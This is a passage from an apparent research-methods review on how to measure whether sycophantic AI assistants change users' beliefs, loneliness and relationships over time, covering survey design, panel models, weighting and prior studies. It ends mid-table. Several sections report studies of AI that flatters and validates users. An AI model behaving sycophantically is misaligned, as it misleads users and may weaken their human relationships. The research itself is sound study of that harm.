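After counting the validating replies a person received, a researcher still has to decide what those replies might have changed. The woman who quarrelled with her sister might change her mind about who does more for their father, or become surer of her existing opinion. She might also start to distrust her sister, stop ringing her, or take her worries to the assistant instead of a friend. The table gives an invented survey item for each kind of outcome.

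| Outcome | Sample item | How it could change while the others stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | "My sister does her fair share for our father" (1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree) | She sees the visiting rota and answers 5 instead of 3, but feels no different about her sister |
| Certainty | "How sure are you of that answer?" (0–100%) | She still answers 3, but is now 90% sure instead of 60% |
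| Extremity | None; researchers take the distance between the belief answer and the midpoint, 4 | Half of a group moves from 3 to 2 and half from 5 to 6, so the average belief stays at 4 |
| Judgement of a person | "My sister means well" (1–7) | She thinks her sister does as little as before, but now blames selfishness instead of a busy job |
| Choice of adviser | "How likely are you to take a personal problem to your assistant? To a friend or relative?" (1–7 each) | She asks the assistant first, but its advice leaves her views as they were |
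| Behaviour | "On how many of the past seven days did you speak to your sister?" | She stops ringing to avoid another row, although her opinion has not changed |

Extremity can also stay the same when someone changes sides. A person who moves from 3 to 5 on a scale with a midpoint of 4 is still one point from the middle.

Experiments with AI have also found that one outcome can change while a related one does not. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which users of a sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their social interactions than users of a neutral one, but spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective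 less. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (2026), a 100-day study of adolescents and social media, likewise treats three dimensions of mental health as separate outcomes, because differing effects on each dimension may explain the mixed results of earlier research.

To measure whom people prefer to ask for advice, researchers need separate ratings of the assistant and of friends, because they usually care about the gap between the two. That gap can narrow because people think better of the assistant or because they think worse of their friends, and only the second would suggest damage to a friendship.

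### What repeated questions do to the answers

A study of slow change has to ask the same questions several times, and being asked can change people. In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman had some people predict whether they would agree to collect money for a cancer charity. When the charity later called, 31% of them agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. A weekly question about how close the woman feels to her sister could similarly prompt her to ring.

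*The Anxious Generation Review (Part 2)*, an episode of the podcast Your Parenting Mojo, describes a study in which depression and self-esteem improved both among people who quit Instagram and among those who kept using it. The researchers thought taking part might have made everyone more aware of their use. Without the group that kept using Instagram, all of the improvement would have looked like a benefit of quitting.

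Answering survey questions can itself affect people's later answers, and a control group only accounts for this if it answers the same questions. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with an AI answered questions after each of 12 sessions and at the end of each week, while people without one completed only the first and last surveys, so any difference between these groups could come from the questionnaires as well as the AI. The comparison between sycophantic and neutral AI avoids this because both groups answered the same surveys. Researchers can also measure the effect of a first survey by leaving it out for a random part of each group, a method the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed in 1949.

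*Response shift* is a change in how a respondent understands the scale. Suppose the woman rates how well her sister understands her at 5 in January and 4 in March. Her sister may be listening less, or the drop may be response shift, because the woman has got used to an assistant she never has to explain things to and now expects more of people.

Researchers look for such shifts by testing *measurement invariance*, which means checking whether the answers relate to the underlying feeling in the same way each time. The usual model for each item is

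answer = starting level + weight × closeness + error

Suppose a survey measures closeness with four items: "she understands me", "I can rely on her", "I enjoy her company" and "I would miss her". If closeness falls, all four answers should fall in proportion to their weights. If only the first answer falls, that item's starting level has probably changed, because people now apply a stricter standard to being understood. Researchers check in turn whether the same items still belong together, then whether their weights and finally their starting levels are equal across surveys. All three conditions must hold before researchers can compare averages over time.

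The test fails if people become stricter on every item at once, because this looks the same as a loss of closeness. It also needs more than one item. Researchers can instead ask people to rate the same fictional case in every survey, such as a brother who listens for ten minutes and then changes the subject. If their ratings of him fall, their standards have risen.

Response shift is usually a nuisance, but here it may be part of the effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an AI can "raise the bar against which human relationships are judged". If so, correcting for response shift would remove the effect they want to study. It would be better to report the change in standards and the change in the relationship separately.

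*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. An unusually high score often reflects a bad week as well as a lasting problem, and the bad week passes. If the average doesn't change and scores vary equally in both surveys, the expected second score is

average + correlation between the two surveys × (first score − average)

If loneliness scores average 4 and the correlation between two measurements is 0.7, people who first score 6 will average 5.4 the next time. A company that gave its assistant to these people could report an improvement of 0.6 points even if the assistant had no effect. People often turn to an assistant when a quarrel is at its worst, so before-and-after comparisons of new users are likely to overstate its benefits. In a randomized trial, both groups move back toward the average equally, so the difference between them is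 unaffected.

Finally, participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. Someone who chats with a gushing assistant every other day and is then asked about friends and family can guess the hypothesis. Others who guess it will resist, insisting that the assistant didn't influence them. Ibrahim and colleagues did not tell participants which version they had, and waited until the end to ask how validating it was. The ratings confirmed that participants had noticed how their assistant behaved, so some may also have guessed the hypothesis. Researchers can ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about. They can also tell a random subgroup what result to expect. If this barely changes the answers, guessing is unlikely to explain much of the effect.

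### Asking the other person

A survey of users records only one side of a relationship. This is a particular weakness in research on sycophancy, because a sycophantic assistant may change how the user sees the relationship while the other person behaves as before. Users may also misjudge their own conduct. A user might report that she has been patient with her sister, while her sister might describe three months of curt messages.

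Different informants can give opposite answers. *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being* (Semken and Rossell, 2022) analysed a British survey of 11,884 teenagers and their parents. Based on the teenagers' own answers, those who used social media for seven or more hours a day had 2.7 times the odds of depressive symptoms compared with those who used none. Based on their parents' answers, the heavy users had about half the odds of serious emotional and behavioural difficulties.

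It isn't clear whether to believe the parents or the teenagers. Parents may miss a low mood, and a teenager who is quietly on the phone may cause fewer visible problems. Gloomy teenagers may overstate both their hours of use and their unhappiness, which would create a link between the two in their own answers but not in their parents'. The two groups also filled in different questionnaires, so the contrast may come as much from the questions as from who answered them. A study of AI should therefore ask both sisters the same questions, such as how often they spoke that week and whether their last disagreement ended well.

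A report from a partner or sibling has its own biases, since that person is a party to any quarrel. The people whose relationships have suffered most are the least likely to persuade the other person to take part. If estranged pairs drop out, a study of couples or siblings will miss estrangement, the outcome that is most important to detect.

If the woman keeps a diary, noting each evening whether she consulted the assistant, whether she spoke to her sister and how it went, researchers don't have to rely on her memory of the past month. They can also see whether the sympathetic reply or the bad phone call came first. But she has to fill in about ninety questionnaires in three months, and being asked the same questions repeatedly can itself affect her.

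Observed behaviour depends least on what people think of themselves. With permission, researchers can count calls and messages. They can also ask both sisters to discuss a disagreement for ten minutes and have coders who don't know which assistant the woman used record interruptions and apologies. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an AI and then imagined raising it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to a sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the situation through enough (*d* = 0.26). Because these are forecasts, a follow-up would be needed to show whether the conversation with the friend or relative took place, and a recording to show whether it was harder.

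### Writing as a trace of influence

People's writing can also show change, and samples often exist from before a study began. Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cultivation*, used 235 million posts by 4 million users of Bluesky, a social network where people can choose between feeds run by different developers and communities. They asked whether people who take up a feed begin to write like the posts in it, an idea based on Gerbner's theory of television. They studied a news feed, a science feed and Blacksky, which centres on Black users.

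1. They found the date on which each user first engaged with a feed, for instance by liking, reposting or bookmarking, and required at least 30 days of activity before it.
2. They gave people who never engaged with that feed an artificial starting date, drawn from the real ones.
3. They used more than 500 features of people's earlier activity and writing to estimate how likely each person was to engage, and compared users with similar estimates. For the science feed, this left 56,355 users and 58,943 controls.
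4. They converted posts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how close each person's average was to the feed's. They did the same for style, using pronouns and other function words.

After engaging with a feed, users wrote posts that were closer to it in meaning than the controls' posts were, with a *d* of 0.51 for science, 0.40 for news and 0.19 for Blacksky. Their posts were also closer in style (0.33, 0.27 and 0.43). Users of all three feeds wrote "I" less often than controls and "they" more often. Pal and colleagues also describe a shift towards formal writing. Internet slang was 32 to 47% less common, but an index of analytical writing moved very slightly away from formality.

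The differences in meaning are large enough to take seriously, but the feeds may not have caused them. Someone who becomes interested in science in March may follow the science feed and write about science for the same reason, and matching on February's posts can't rule this out. Posting in a feed also counted as engagement, so the exposure partly overlaps with the outcome. The matching allowed differences of up to 0.15 standard deviations between the groups, and the main estimates compare the groups after exposure without subtracting their initial differences. Many of the smaller differences in word use are therefore hard to distinguish from differences that already existed. Some topics that shifted, such as the White House turkey pardon, come up at the same time each year. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not establish true causality, although they also write that exposure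 "drives convergence". Their data end in March 2024, so they can't show whether the changes lasted.

Even a proven change in language would not prove a change in belief. People adopt the vocabulary of a group to fit in, and someone who uses more angry words may be describing the news. A woman could pick up the word "boundaries" from her assistant and still think of her sister as she always has, or lose all trust in her sister without using any new words. People also paste text that the assistant wrote into their messages, which makes the messages resemble its style even if it has not influenced them. Language becomes useful evidence about belief once researchers have surveyed some of the same people and shown that changes in their writing go with changes in their survey answers.

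### The dispute over teenagers and screens

When a dataset has many outcomes and many ways to analyse them, researchers can reach opposite conclusions from it. The best-known case concerns screen time and teenagers' well-being. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski examined three large surveys covering 355,358 teenagers, including the British one that Semken and Rossell later used. They used *specification curve analysis*, in which researchers run every analysis they could reasonably defend, or a large sample of them, and show all the results in order of size.

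*Improving Transparency*, a chapter of Orben's doctoral thesis, explains how quickly the options multiply. In the British survey, teenagers answered 24 questions about well-being and their caregivers answered 25 others. A researcher could average any combination of questions from one of the two sets, choose one of six measures of technology use, and either include control variables or not. That gives

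(2²⁴ − 1 + 2²⁵ − 1) × 6 × 2 = 603,979,752 analyses

Orben and Przybylski ran 20,004 of these analyses. The table shows the median result for the British data. A coefficient of −0.05 means that teenagers whose technology use is one standard deviation higher have, on average, well-being 0.05 standard deviations lower.

| Analyses included | Median coefficient |
|---|---|
| All | −0.032 |
| Well-being reported by teenagers | −0.046 |
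| Well-being reported by caregivers | About 0 |
| Without control variables | −0.068 |
| With control variables | −0.005 |
| Social media only | −0.056 |
| Electronic games only | +0.013 |

Across the three surveys, technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. In the British data, wearing glasses was more negatively associated with well-being than technology use was. In an American survey, eating potatoes was nearly as negatively associated with it as technology use. Orben and Przybylski concluded that the effects were too small to justify changing policy.

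Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2020) objected in the same journal, in *Underestimating digital media harm*. In a second commentary, *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) set out six analytical choices that they thought had shrunk the link in a related paper by Orben and Przybylski. These included combining social media with television and phone calls, combining girls with boys, and controlling for closeness to parents, which heavy use might itself reduce. The number of friends in the Character.AI survey presents the same difficulty.

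Another objection was that a correlation hides the risk to heavy users. In Irish data, 12.0% of heavy weekday users had adjustment problems, compared with 6.4% of light users. These rates can describe the same data as the figure of 0.4% of the variation, although they sound far more serious. If one teenager in ten were a heavy user and the rest were light users, the rates would give a correlation of about 0.07, or 0.4% of the variation. Neither figure shows that screens caused the problems.

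Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman recount in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that in 2022 Twenge and colleagues ran their own specification curve on the same three surveys. Twenge's team found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls, with median coefficients ranging from −0.11 to −0.24.

Semken and Rossell explain that the median of such a curve can mislead because it gives equal weight to analyses with and without control variables, although only one of the two may be right. They simulated data in which the exposure had no effect but a third factor influenced the outcome. The median was near 0.5 instead of zero, and the test gave a false positive every time. A median can also hide opposite results, as with the teenagers and their parents. Their own analysis doesn't settle whether technology is harmful, since they too report only associations.

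In the British data, the coefficients of −0.068 and −0.005 rest on different assumptions about cause and effect. The −0.005 estimate is better if the controls are true confounders, but not if heavy use affects them. The overall median of −0.032 lies between the two and corresponds to neither assumption. Rohrer and colleagues point out that pooling analyses is only informative if all of them address the same question. A specification curve is still a good way to show readers how much the result depends on each analytic choice.

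Researchers still disagree about whether social media harms adolescents. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared three prominent American reports from 2023 and 2024 and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped. The Surgeon General's office wanted to limit children's access to social media, while the National Academies found that the research did not show harm across the population. In the same volume, Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, argue that it does cause such harm. They ask whether the product is reasonably safe for children, which is a different question from how much of the variation in well-being it explains.

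### What preregistration fixes

Researchers can remove some of this flexibility by *preregistering* a study, which means publishing their hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis before they see the data. They can then no longer test six outcomes and present the one that changed as the one they had planned to study. Readers can also see where the researchers departed from the plan.

Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered their trial and list where they departed from the plan. They had planned to adjust for participants' initial preference for advice from AI over advice from people, but left this out because the first survey asked about "an AI chatbot" in general, while the weekly surveys asked about the chatbot each participant was using. Including the adjustment led to the same conclusion. They also had not specified in advance how to calculate *d*. For outcomes measured repeatedly, they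 divided by the standard deviation of participants' average ratings, which is usually smaller than that of single ratings and so gives a larger *d*. Their effect sizes for weekly and one-off outcomes are therefore not directly comparable.

Preregistration would not have shown whether closeness to parents was a confounder or a consequence of screen use, and it can't fix a badly worded question. It is also less convincing for data that already exist. Anyone can download the big surveys of teenagers, so, as *Improving Transparency* points out, researchers cannot prove that they wrote their plan before looking at the results. Researchers who collect chat histories can do better by developing their analysis on data from half of the participants, publishing it, and only then opening the data from the other half.

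## Following the same people over time without assigning their AI use

Researchers could survey several hundred people every few months who use whatever AI assistant they like. The answers would show whether loneliness came before or after heavy use, which a single survey cannot show.

Researchers usually analyse such data with the *cross-lagged panel model*. Each round of questions is a *wave*, and two equations predict each wave's answers from those of the wave before:

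belief(t) = a × belief(t−1) + b × exposure(t−1) + error

exposure(t) = c × exposure(t−1) + d × belief(t−1) + error

The same equations work if belief is replaced with loneliness or any other outcome. The coefficients a and c measure how far people who scored high at one wave still score high at the next. The coefficient b is the link between exposure and later belief among people who started with the same belief, so researchers read it as influence. They read d, the link between belief and later exposure, as selection. If b and d are both positive, the data seem to show a reinforcing spiral. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) cites a review of 270 articles on such two-way relationships, in which more than 90% of the models were of this kind.

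### How stable differences pass for effects

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that the model can produce estimates of effects that don't exist. It has no term for lasting differences between people, such as some being lonelier than others year after year, and treats everyone as fluctuating around the same average.

Suppose 200 people have a usual loneliness score of 5 and usually spend 5 hours a week with an assistant, while another 200 usually score 3 and spend 3 hours. At each wave, a coin toss puts each person's loneliness one point above or below its usual level, and a separate toss puts their use one hour above or below its usual level. Use has no effect on loneliness, and loneliness at one wave has no effect on use at the next.

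Now take the 200 people who score exactly 4 in January.

| AI use in January | People | Average loneliness in January | Average loneliness in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 50 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 hours | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 hours | 50 | 4 | 3 |

The heavy users, who used the assistant for 6 hours, are all habitually lonely people who had a good January. The light users, who used it for 2 hours, are all habitually contented people who had a bad one. The two groups were therefore equally lonely in January, and by March each has returned to its usual level. As a result, the heavy users seem to have become lonelier and the light users less lonely. Across all 400 people, the cross-lagged model gives a b of 0.33, about seven times its standard error, and a d of 0.33. A researcher would therefore report a spiral even though neither variable affects the other.

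The remedy that Hamaker and colleagues proposed is the *random-intercept* version of the model. It first splits every answer into three parts:

belief(t) = average of everyone at wave t + person's usual difference from that average + departure(t)

It does the same for exposure, and then applies the two equations to the departures alone:

belief departure(t) = a × belief departure(t−1) + b × exposure departure(t−1) + error

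exposure departure(t) = c × exposure departure(t−1) + d × belief departure(t−1) + error

The coefficient b is now a within-person effect, the link between using the assistant more than usual and being lonelier than usual at the next wave. In the example, the departures from usual are coin tosses, so b is zero. Links within a person and links between people can have opposite signs. Usami gives the example of exercise, which can trigger a heart attack during exertion, although people who exercise regularly have fewer heart attacks.

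The random-intercept model needs at least three waves, because stable differences between people show up as correlations that don't weaken as the waves get further apart. In the example, loneliness in January correlates at 0.5 with loneliness in both March and May. If people had no usual level and the standard model were right, the correlation between January and May would be only 0.33. With two waves, a researcher has only the correlation between January and March and can't tell which model is right. In the review that Usami cites, 39% of the studies had only two waves.

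The one-year study of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues also had two waves. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship (a standardised coefficient of 0.32) and confided in them more (0.28), even after the researchers accounted for earlier levels of both. These habits may reinforce one another over time, as Zhang and colleagues say, but people who are fond of chatbots would score high on all of these measures in both waves, which could produce the same coefficients.

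The choice of model often matters in real data. Usami applied both versions to six waves of answers from 4,671 adolescents in Minnesota about smoking and how much of it they saw in films. The cross-lagged coefficients differed in size, statistical significance and even sign, and the random-intercept model fitted the data better.

### Whether to set lasting differences aside

Ulrich Orth and colleagues defended the standard model in 2021, after comparing seven models on data about self-esteem and depression. They argued that researchers should choose a model based on their theory, and that the standard model suits theories about lasting differences between people. Hamaker (2023) acknowledges in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* that many psychological theories concern such differences.

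This is a serious objection for anyone studying cumulative effects. In the earlier example of a daily nudge of 0.01 standard deviations and a retention of 0.99, the shift is close to its ceiling of 1.0 after two years of steady use. If the first survey happens then, the whole shift is part of the user's usual level, and the random-intercept model excludes it from the estimate of b. If she then uses the assistant 50% more for a month, her belief shifts by a further 0.13. Researchers would estimate b only from this departure, so they would miss most of the effect of her regular use.

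Oliver Lüdtke and Alexander Robitzsch also think the standard model can be useful if researchers add answers from earlier waves to it. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, a reply to critics of the standard model, similarly argues that adjusting for measured characteristics is often a reasonable alternative to random intercepts. That is true if researchers adjust for everything that matters, but the first survey of Character.AI users did not.

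Richard Lucas argued the opposite in 2023, in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*. In data he simulated under realistic assumptions, the standard model was very likely to find effects that did not exist and sometimes underestimated real ones. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* describes a test on data from a large longitudinal study. The researchers randomly picked pairs of variables with correlations between 0.20 and 0.70 and fitted the standard model to each pair. They found "significant causal effects" in 98% of the pairs, and the median effect was larger than the median in published research. A significant coefficient from the standard model therefore adds little to what researchers already knew from the correlation.

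The defenders are right about what the random-intercept model leaves out, but the standard model doesn't recover it. In the coin-toss example, AI didn't cause the lasting differences between people, yet they still produced an apparent effect in the standard model. Neither model can distinguish a shift that built up before the first survey from a difference that was always there. To tell them apart, researchers need people who were first surveyed before they started using the assistant.

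The random-intercept model can also produce false effects, because it removes confounders that stay the same, such as a shy temperament, but not ones that come and go. A breakup that affects someone through two waves could raise both their AI use and their loneliness above their usual levels. Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues, in *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models*, simulated temporary influences like this and found that the model produced false effects. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2024), in *A note on the occurrence of the illusory between-person component*, discuss a second problem, which is that the "stable" part may not be real. Over three waves a few weeks apart, a belief that is changing very slowly looks much like one that is fixed.

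### Crime news in Sweden

A Swedish panel study shows how these disputes affect the interpretation of a finding. Cöster and Shehata (2024), in *From Cultivation to Self-Cultivation*, combined cultivation theory with the idea of reinforcing spirals to ask whether people's choice of news and their beliefs about violent crime strengthen each other. Like Gerbner's group, they started by analyzing content, coding 904 articles about violent crime from traditional outlets and from alternative news sites, which present themselves as offering views missing from the mainstream. The trend in crime was portrayed as bad in 43.7% of the alternative articles, compared with 30.4% of the public broadcaster's and 13.7% of those from other traditional outlets.

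A panel then answered surveys in spring 2018, the following winter and October 2019. Participants rated statements such as "Violent crimes have increased in Sweden during the past year" and reported how often they used traditional outlets and how often they looked for alternative news. The models included 2,494 people, of whom 1,508 completed all three waves.

| | Traditional news | Alternative news |
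|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a negative view of crime trends | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| News use → later view of crime | Not significant | 0.04 |
| View of crime → later news use | Not significant | 0.08 |

Cöster and Shehata conclude that a spiral exists for alternative news, in which selection is stronger than influence. They propose the term *self-cultivation* for picking the messages that then shape one's beliefs. The idea fits AI assistants well, since users choose the topic and often hint at the answer they want.

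However, they used the standard model, and stable differences could account for both coefficients. Suppose people's views on crime correlate at 0.80 between successive waves and their use of alternative news at 0.64. These figures are invented but plausible. If the link of 0.21 between the two comes entirely from lasting differences, it is the same whichever waves researchers compare. The standard model would then give

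news use → later view: (0.21 − 0.80 × 0.21) / (1 − 0.21²) = 0.04

view → later news use: (0.21 − 0.64 × 0.21) / (1 − 0.21²) = 0.08

These are the published results to two decimal places. Selection looks stronger than influence here only because the measure of news use is less stable. By the same reasoning, the coefficients should be smaller for traditional news, because its link with beliefs was weaker, so the lack of an effect there doesn't rule out this explanation. After checking how well their models fitted, Cöster and Shehata also let answers in the first wave predict answers in the third directly, which models often need when people differ in lasting ways. With three waves, they could also have tried the random-intercept version.

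Their measure of alternative news is another problem, which they discuss. In one item, they asked how often people looked for news "that reports on societal issues the way I see them". Someone who scores high on this item is reporting a motive as well as an exposure, which could inflate the apparent selection effect. Researchers surveying AI use would make the same mistake if they measured exposure to sycophancy by asking how often people turn to an assistant that understands them.

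Cöster and Shehata also expect self-cultivation to drive beliefs further apart. Over the year and a half of their study, the average view of crime stayed close to 3.4 on a five-point scale. The standard deviation was 1.51 in the first wave, 1.10 in the second and 1.11 in the third, so opinions did not spread out. The data don't show a spiral in progress, though one may have ended before the study started.

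### How far apart the waves should be

The coefficients in a cross-lagged model also depend on the time between surveys. If nothing renews an effect, the share left at the next survey depends on how much of it persists from one day to the next and how many days have passed.

| Gap between waves | Retention 0.95 | Retention 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 70% | 93% |
| 1 month | 21% | 74% |
| 4 months | 0.2% | 30% |
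| 1 year | 0% | 3% |

A study with waves four months apart could find nothing even if every conversation had an effect that lasted for weeks. People who use an assistant heavily in January often still do in May, which renews the effect, but the coefficient then depends on how steady their habits are as well as how strong the effect is. Researchers also can't directly compare a coefficient of 0.04 over nine months with one of 0.16 over eight weeks.

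Shorter gaps between surveys leave less change to detect. A week of nudges at 0.01 standard deviations a day shifts a belief by less than 0.07 standard deviations, which few surveys could detect. An effect that appears within hours mostly shows up as a correlation between use and loneliness in the same wave, which neither cross-lagged coefficient captures. A sensible compromise is to survey the same people briefly and often over a long period, so that researchers can estimate the effect over gaps of several lengths.

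### Loneliness and AI companionship

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Elizabeth Dunn and Dunigan Folk (*Psychological Science*, 2026), is one of the largest panel studies of AI use so far. It surveyed 2,149 adults from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia in four waves, four months apart. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 979 people completed all four waves and another 466 completed three. At each wave, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, for instance for company or for advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% reported any such use.

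Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. On a single question about emotional isolation, feeling more isolated predicted more chatbot use later, and more chatbot use predicted feeling more isolated later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but increased use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by arguing that social connection is closer to a person's stable self-image, so chatbots would be slower to change it. That is plausible, and it fits the distinction between temporary feelings and lasting views. But researchers are also less likely to detect an effect on a measure that hardly changes within people. Finding a significant effect on one measure but not the other does not show that the two effects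 differ in size.

Folk and Dunn asked about major life events, such as moving house, breaking up or becoming a parent, that might explain the link between social connection and chatbot use. Hedrih reports that breakups were followed by weaker feelings of social connection but not by more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to have produced the link. Other passing troubles, such as a difficult job or a bout of depression, could still have weakened social connection and increased chatbot use. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Their evidence for selection is firmer than their other finding because it appears on both measures.

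Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, concludes that support from chatbots may ease loneliness directly while adding to it through social anxiety. Hu surveyed Chinese students at four colleges three times, about eight weeks apart, and analysed the 1,200 who completed every wave. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second wave were less lonely at the third (−0.17), but the link between the first and second waves was weaker and not significant (−0.04). Feeling supported also predicted greater social anxiety at the next wave (0.16 both times), which in turn predicted more loneliness (0.20 and 0.23).

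These results are weak evidence of cause and effect. Hu tried the random-intercept model, but the software did not reach a stable solution, so the conclusions rest on the standard model. As in the Swedish study, that model fitted acceptably only once first-wave answers could predict third-wave answers directly. The estimate of −0.17 also depends on the controls, since it was −0.09 with minimal adjustment. Perceived support is a feeling about the chatbot, and contented students may report it more readily whatever the chatbot writes.

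The studies by Zhang, by Folk and Dunn, and by Hu all concern loneliness or well-being. None of them measured what the chatbots wrote or whether users' beliefs about particular people or issues changed, so they provide almost no evidence on how sycophancy affects belief.

### When friends are both cause and consequence

Adjusting for passing troubles is harder when the assistant may have caused some of them. Suppose heavy use in January leads a person to see less of her friends by March. Seeing them less then leads her to use the assistant more in April and makes her lonelier in May. As in the Character.AI survey, researchers can go wrong whether or not they adjust for time with friends, and here both problems occur in the same data.

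*Inverse-probability weighting* avoids this choice. Epidemiologists developed it for treatments such as the HIV drug zidovudine, which doctors tended to prescribe to patients whose immune-cell counts had dropped, and which then changed those counts. The method works by counting some people more than others:

1. At each wave, researchers estimate each person's probability of the exposure they actually had, given their earlier use, friendships, loneliness and so on.
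2. They give each person a weight of one divided by that probability, so that people who behaved unexpectedly for their circumstances count for more.
3. For a history of several waves, they multiply the weights from each wave.
4. They compare the outcomes of different histories in the weighted group, for instance heavy use throughout against light use throughout.

In a hypothetical study, 100 people rarely see friends in March and 100 often do. In April, 75 of the isolated people and 25 of the sociable ones use the assistant heavily. In May, the isolated people average 5 for loneliness and the sociable ones 3, regardless of how much they used the assistant in April. The heavy users therefore average 4.5 and the light users 3.5, but this gap comes entirely from how often they saw friends in March.

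Each of the 75 isolated heavy users gets a weight of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each of the 25 sociable heavy users gets a weight of 1/0.25, or 4. They now count as 100 isolated and 100 sociable people, with an average loneliness of 4. The weighted light users also average 4, so the gap disappears. Friendship no longer predicts who used the assistant in April, as if researchers had assigned use by coin toss. But the weighting doesn't hold friendship constant, so if January's use led people to lose friends, that harm remains in the comparison of whole histories.

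Unlike random assignment, the method still requires researchers to have measured every important confounder. It also fails if some kinds of people never have one of the exposures. If every isolated person used the assistant heavily, there would be no isolated light users to weight. Even without such gaps, long histories can produce very large weights. Someone who makes a choice with a probability of 0.25 in each of twelve months would have a weight of almost 17 million, so researchers rescale the weights and often cap the largest.

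Mulder, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Effects of Time-Varying Exposures*, compared weighting with cross-lagged models. They found that the stronger assumptions of cross-lagged models do not always lead to more bias, even when some of those assumptions are wrong. They still advise psychologists to learn the weighting methods. For AI, weighting may be most useful with donated chat histories, which record how use changed between surveys.

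### The dispute over violent video games

Researchers can agree closely on a longitudinal coefficient and still disagree about what it means. In 2018, Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull pooled 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people for three months to four years. After adjusting for earlier aggression, they found that playing violent video games predicted later physical aggression with a coefficient of 0.11. Adjusting for other factors as well reduced it to about 0.08. They concluded that playing violent games is associated with increases in aggression over time.

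Two years later, Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Christopher Ferguson pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found an effect of 0.06. They concluded that long-term studies do not support a meaningful link. They considered effects below 0.10 too small to distinguish from errors caused by flawed methods, and found smaller effects in the better studies.

The estimates of 0.08 and 0.06 are similar, and the conclusions differ mainly because the two papers applied different tests. Prescott and colleagues asked whether the link was reliably above zero, while Drummond and colleagues asked whether it was larger than the likely biases could produce. The second test is better for deciding whether games cause aggression, because most studies of this kind adjust for earlier aggression without separating out stable differences between people, which can easily produce coefficients of this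 size. But 0.10 is a poor cutoff for deciding whether a real effect matters. A well-run experiment could establish a true effect of 0.06, but pooling panel studies that share a bias could not.

Drummond and colleagues also tested accumulation directly. If each hour of play adds a little lasting aggression, studies with longer follow-ups should find larger effects, but they found smaller ones. This is evidence against strong accumulation, but it is weaker than it seems, because a child's favourite games at the start of a four-year study are weak evidence of what the child played in the third year. The same test would be more convincing for AI if researchers had logs of use for the whole period.

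### Averages that hide opposite effects

All these models estimate one coefficient for everyone, although an assistant may make some users more hostile towards a relative and help others see the relative's side.

In 2013, the communication researchers Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter proposed that people's susceptibility to media depends on their temperament and existing views, their stage of development, and the people around them. Hu found a pattern of the last kind. Among students with strong support from friends and family, feeling supported by chatbots predicted lower loneliness (−0.29), while among those with little human support there was almost no link (−0.02). If this holds up, the students who most need company benefit least from chatbots. But the comparison comes from the same standard model and shares its weaknesses.

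In 2020, Ine Beyens, Valkenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each person. They asked 63 Dutch adolescents about their social media use and mood six times a day for a week, collecting 2,155 responses. After passively browsing social media, 46% of the adolescents felt better, 10% felt worse and 44% felt no different. A group average would have suggested a small benefit and hidden the adolescents who felt worse.

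The percentages are less certain than they look. With about 34 answers per person, correlations calculated separately for each adolescent would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.17, even if all 63 reacted identically. The study's statistical model pulls extreme estimates towards the group average, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A second week of data from the same people would show whether those who felt worse the first time did so again. The study measured mood changes over hours, so it can't show whether anyone's well-being shifted over months.

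Personal effects probably vary more with AI assistants than with television or social media, since each user receives different replies. They also take a lot of data to measure. If the woman filled in her diary every evening for three months, her ninety entries would still leave a margin of error of about 0.2 either way on the correlation between consulting the assistant and speaking to her sister. Researchers could detect a strong reaction in one person with ninety entries, but to detect weaker ones they would have to group people by characteristics chosen in advance, such as how much support they have from friends.

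## Trials that assign an AI's behaviour for several weeks

A trial would randomly assign the woman's assistant either to take her side every time or to stay impartial, so confounding would be much less of a worry than in a survey. Several teams have run such trials over two to four weeks. They provide the best evidence so far on whether an AI's behaviour changes its users, but an effect present after three weeks has not necessarily built up over those weeks.

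### When an effect has accumulated

Suppose two trials end with the same difference between users of a sycophantic and a neutral assistant, in standard deviations.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
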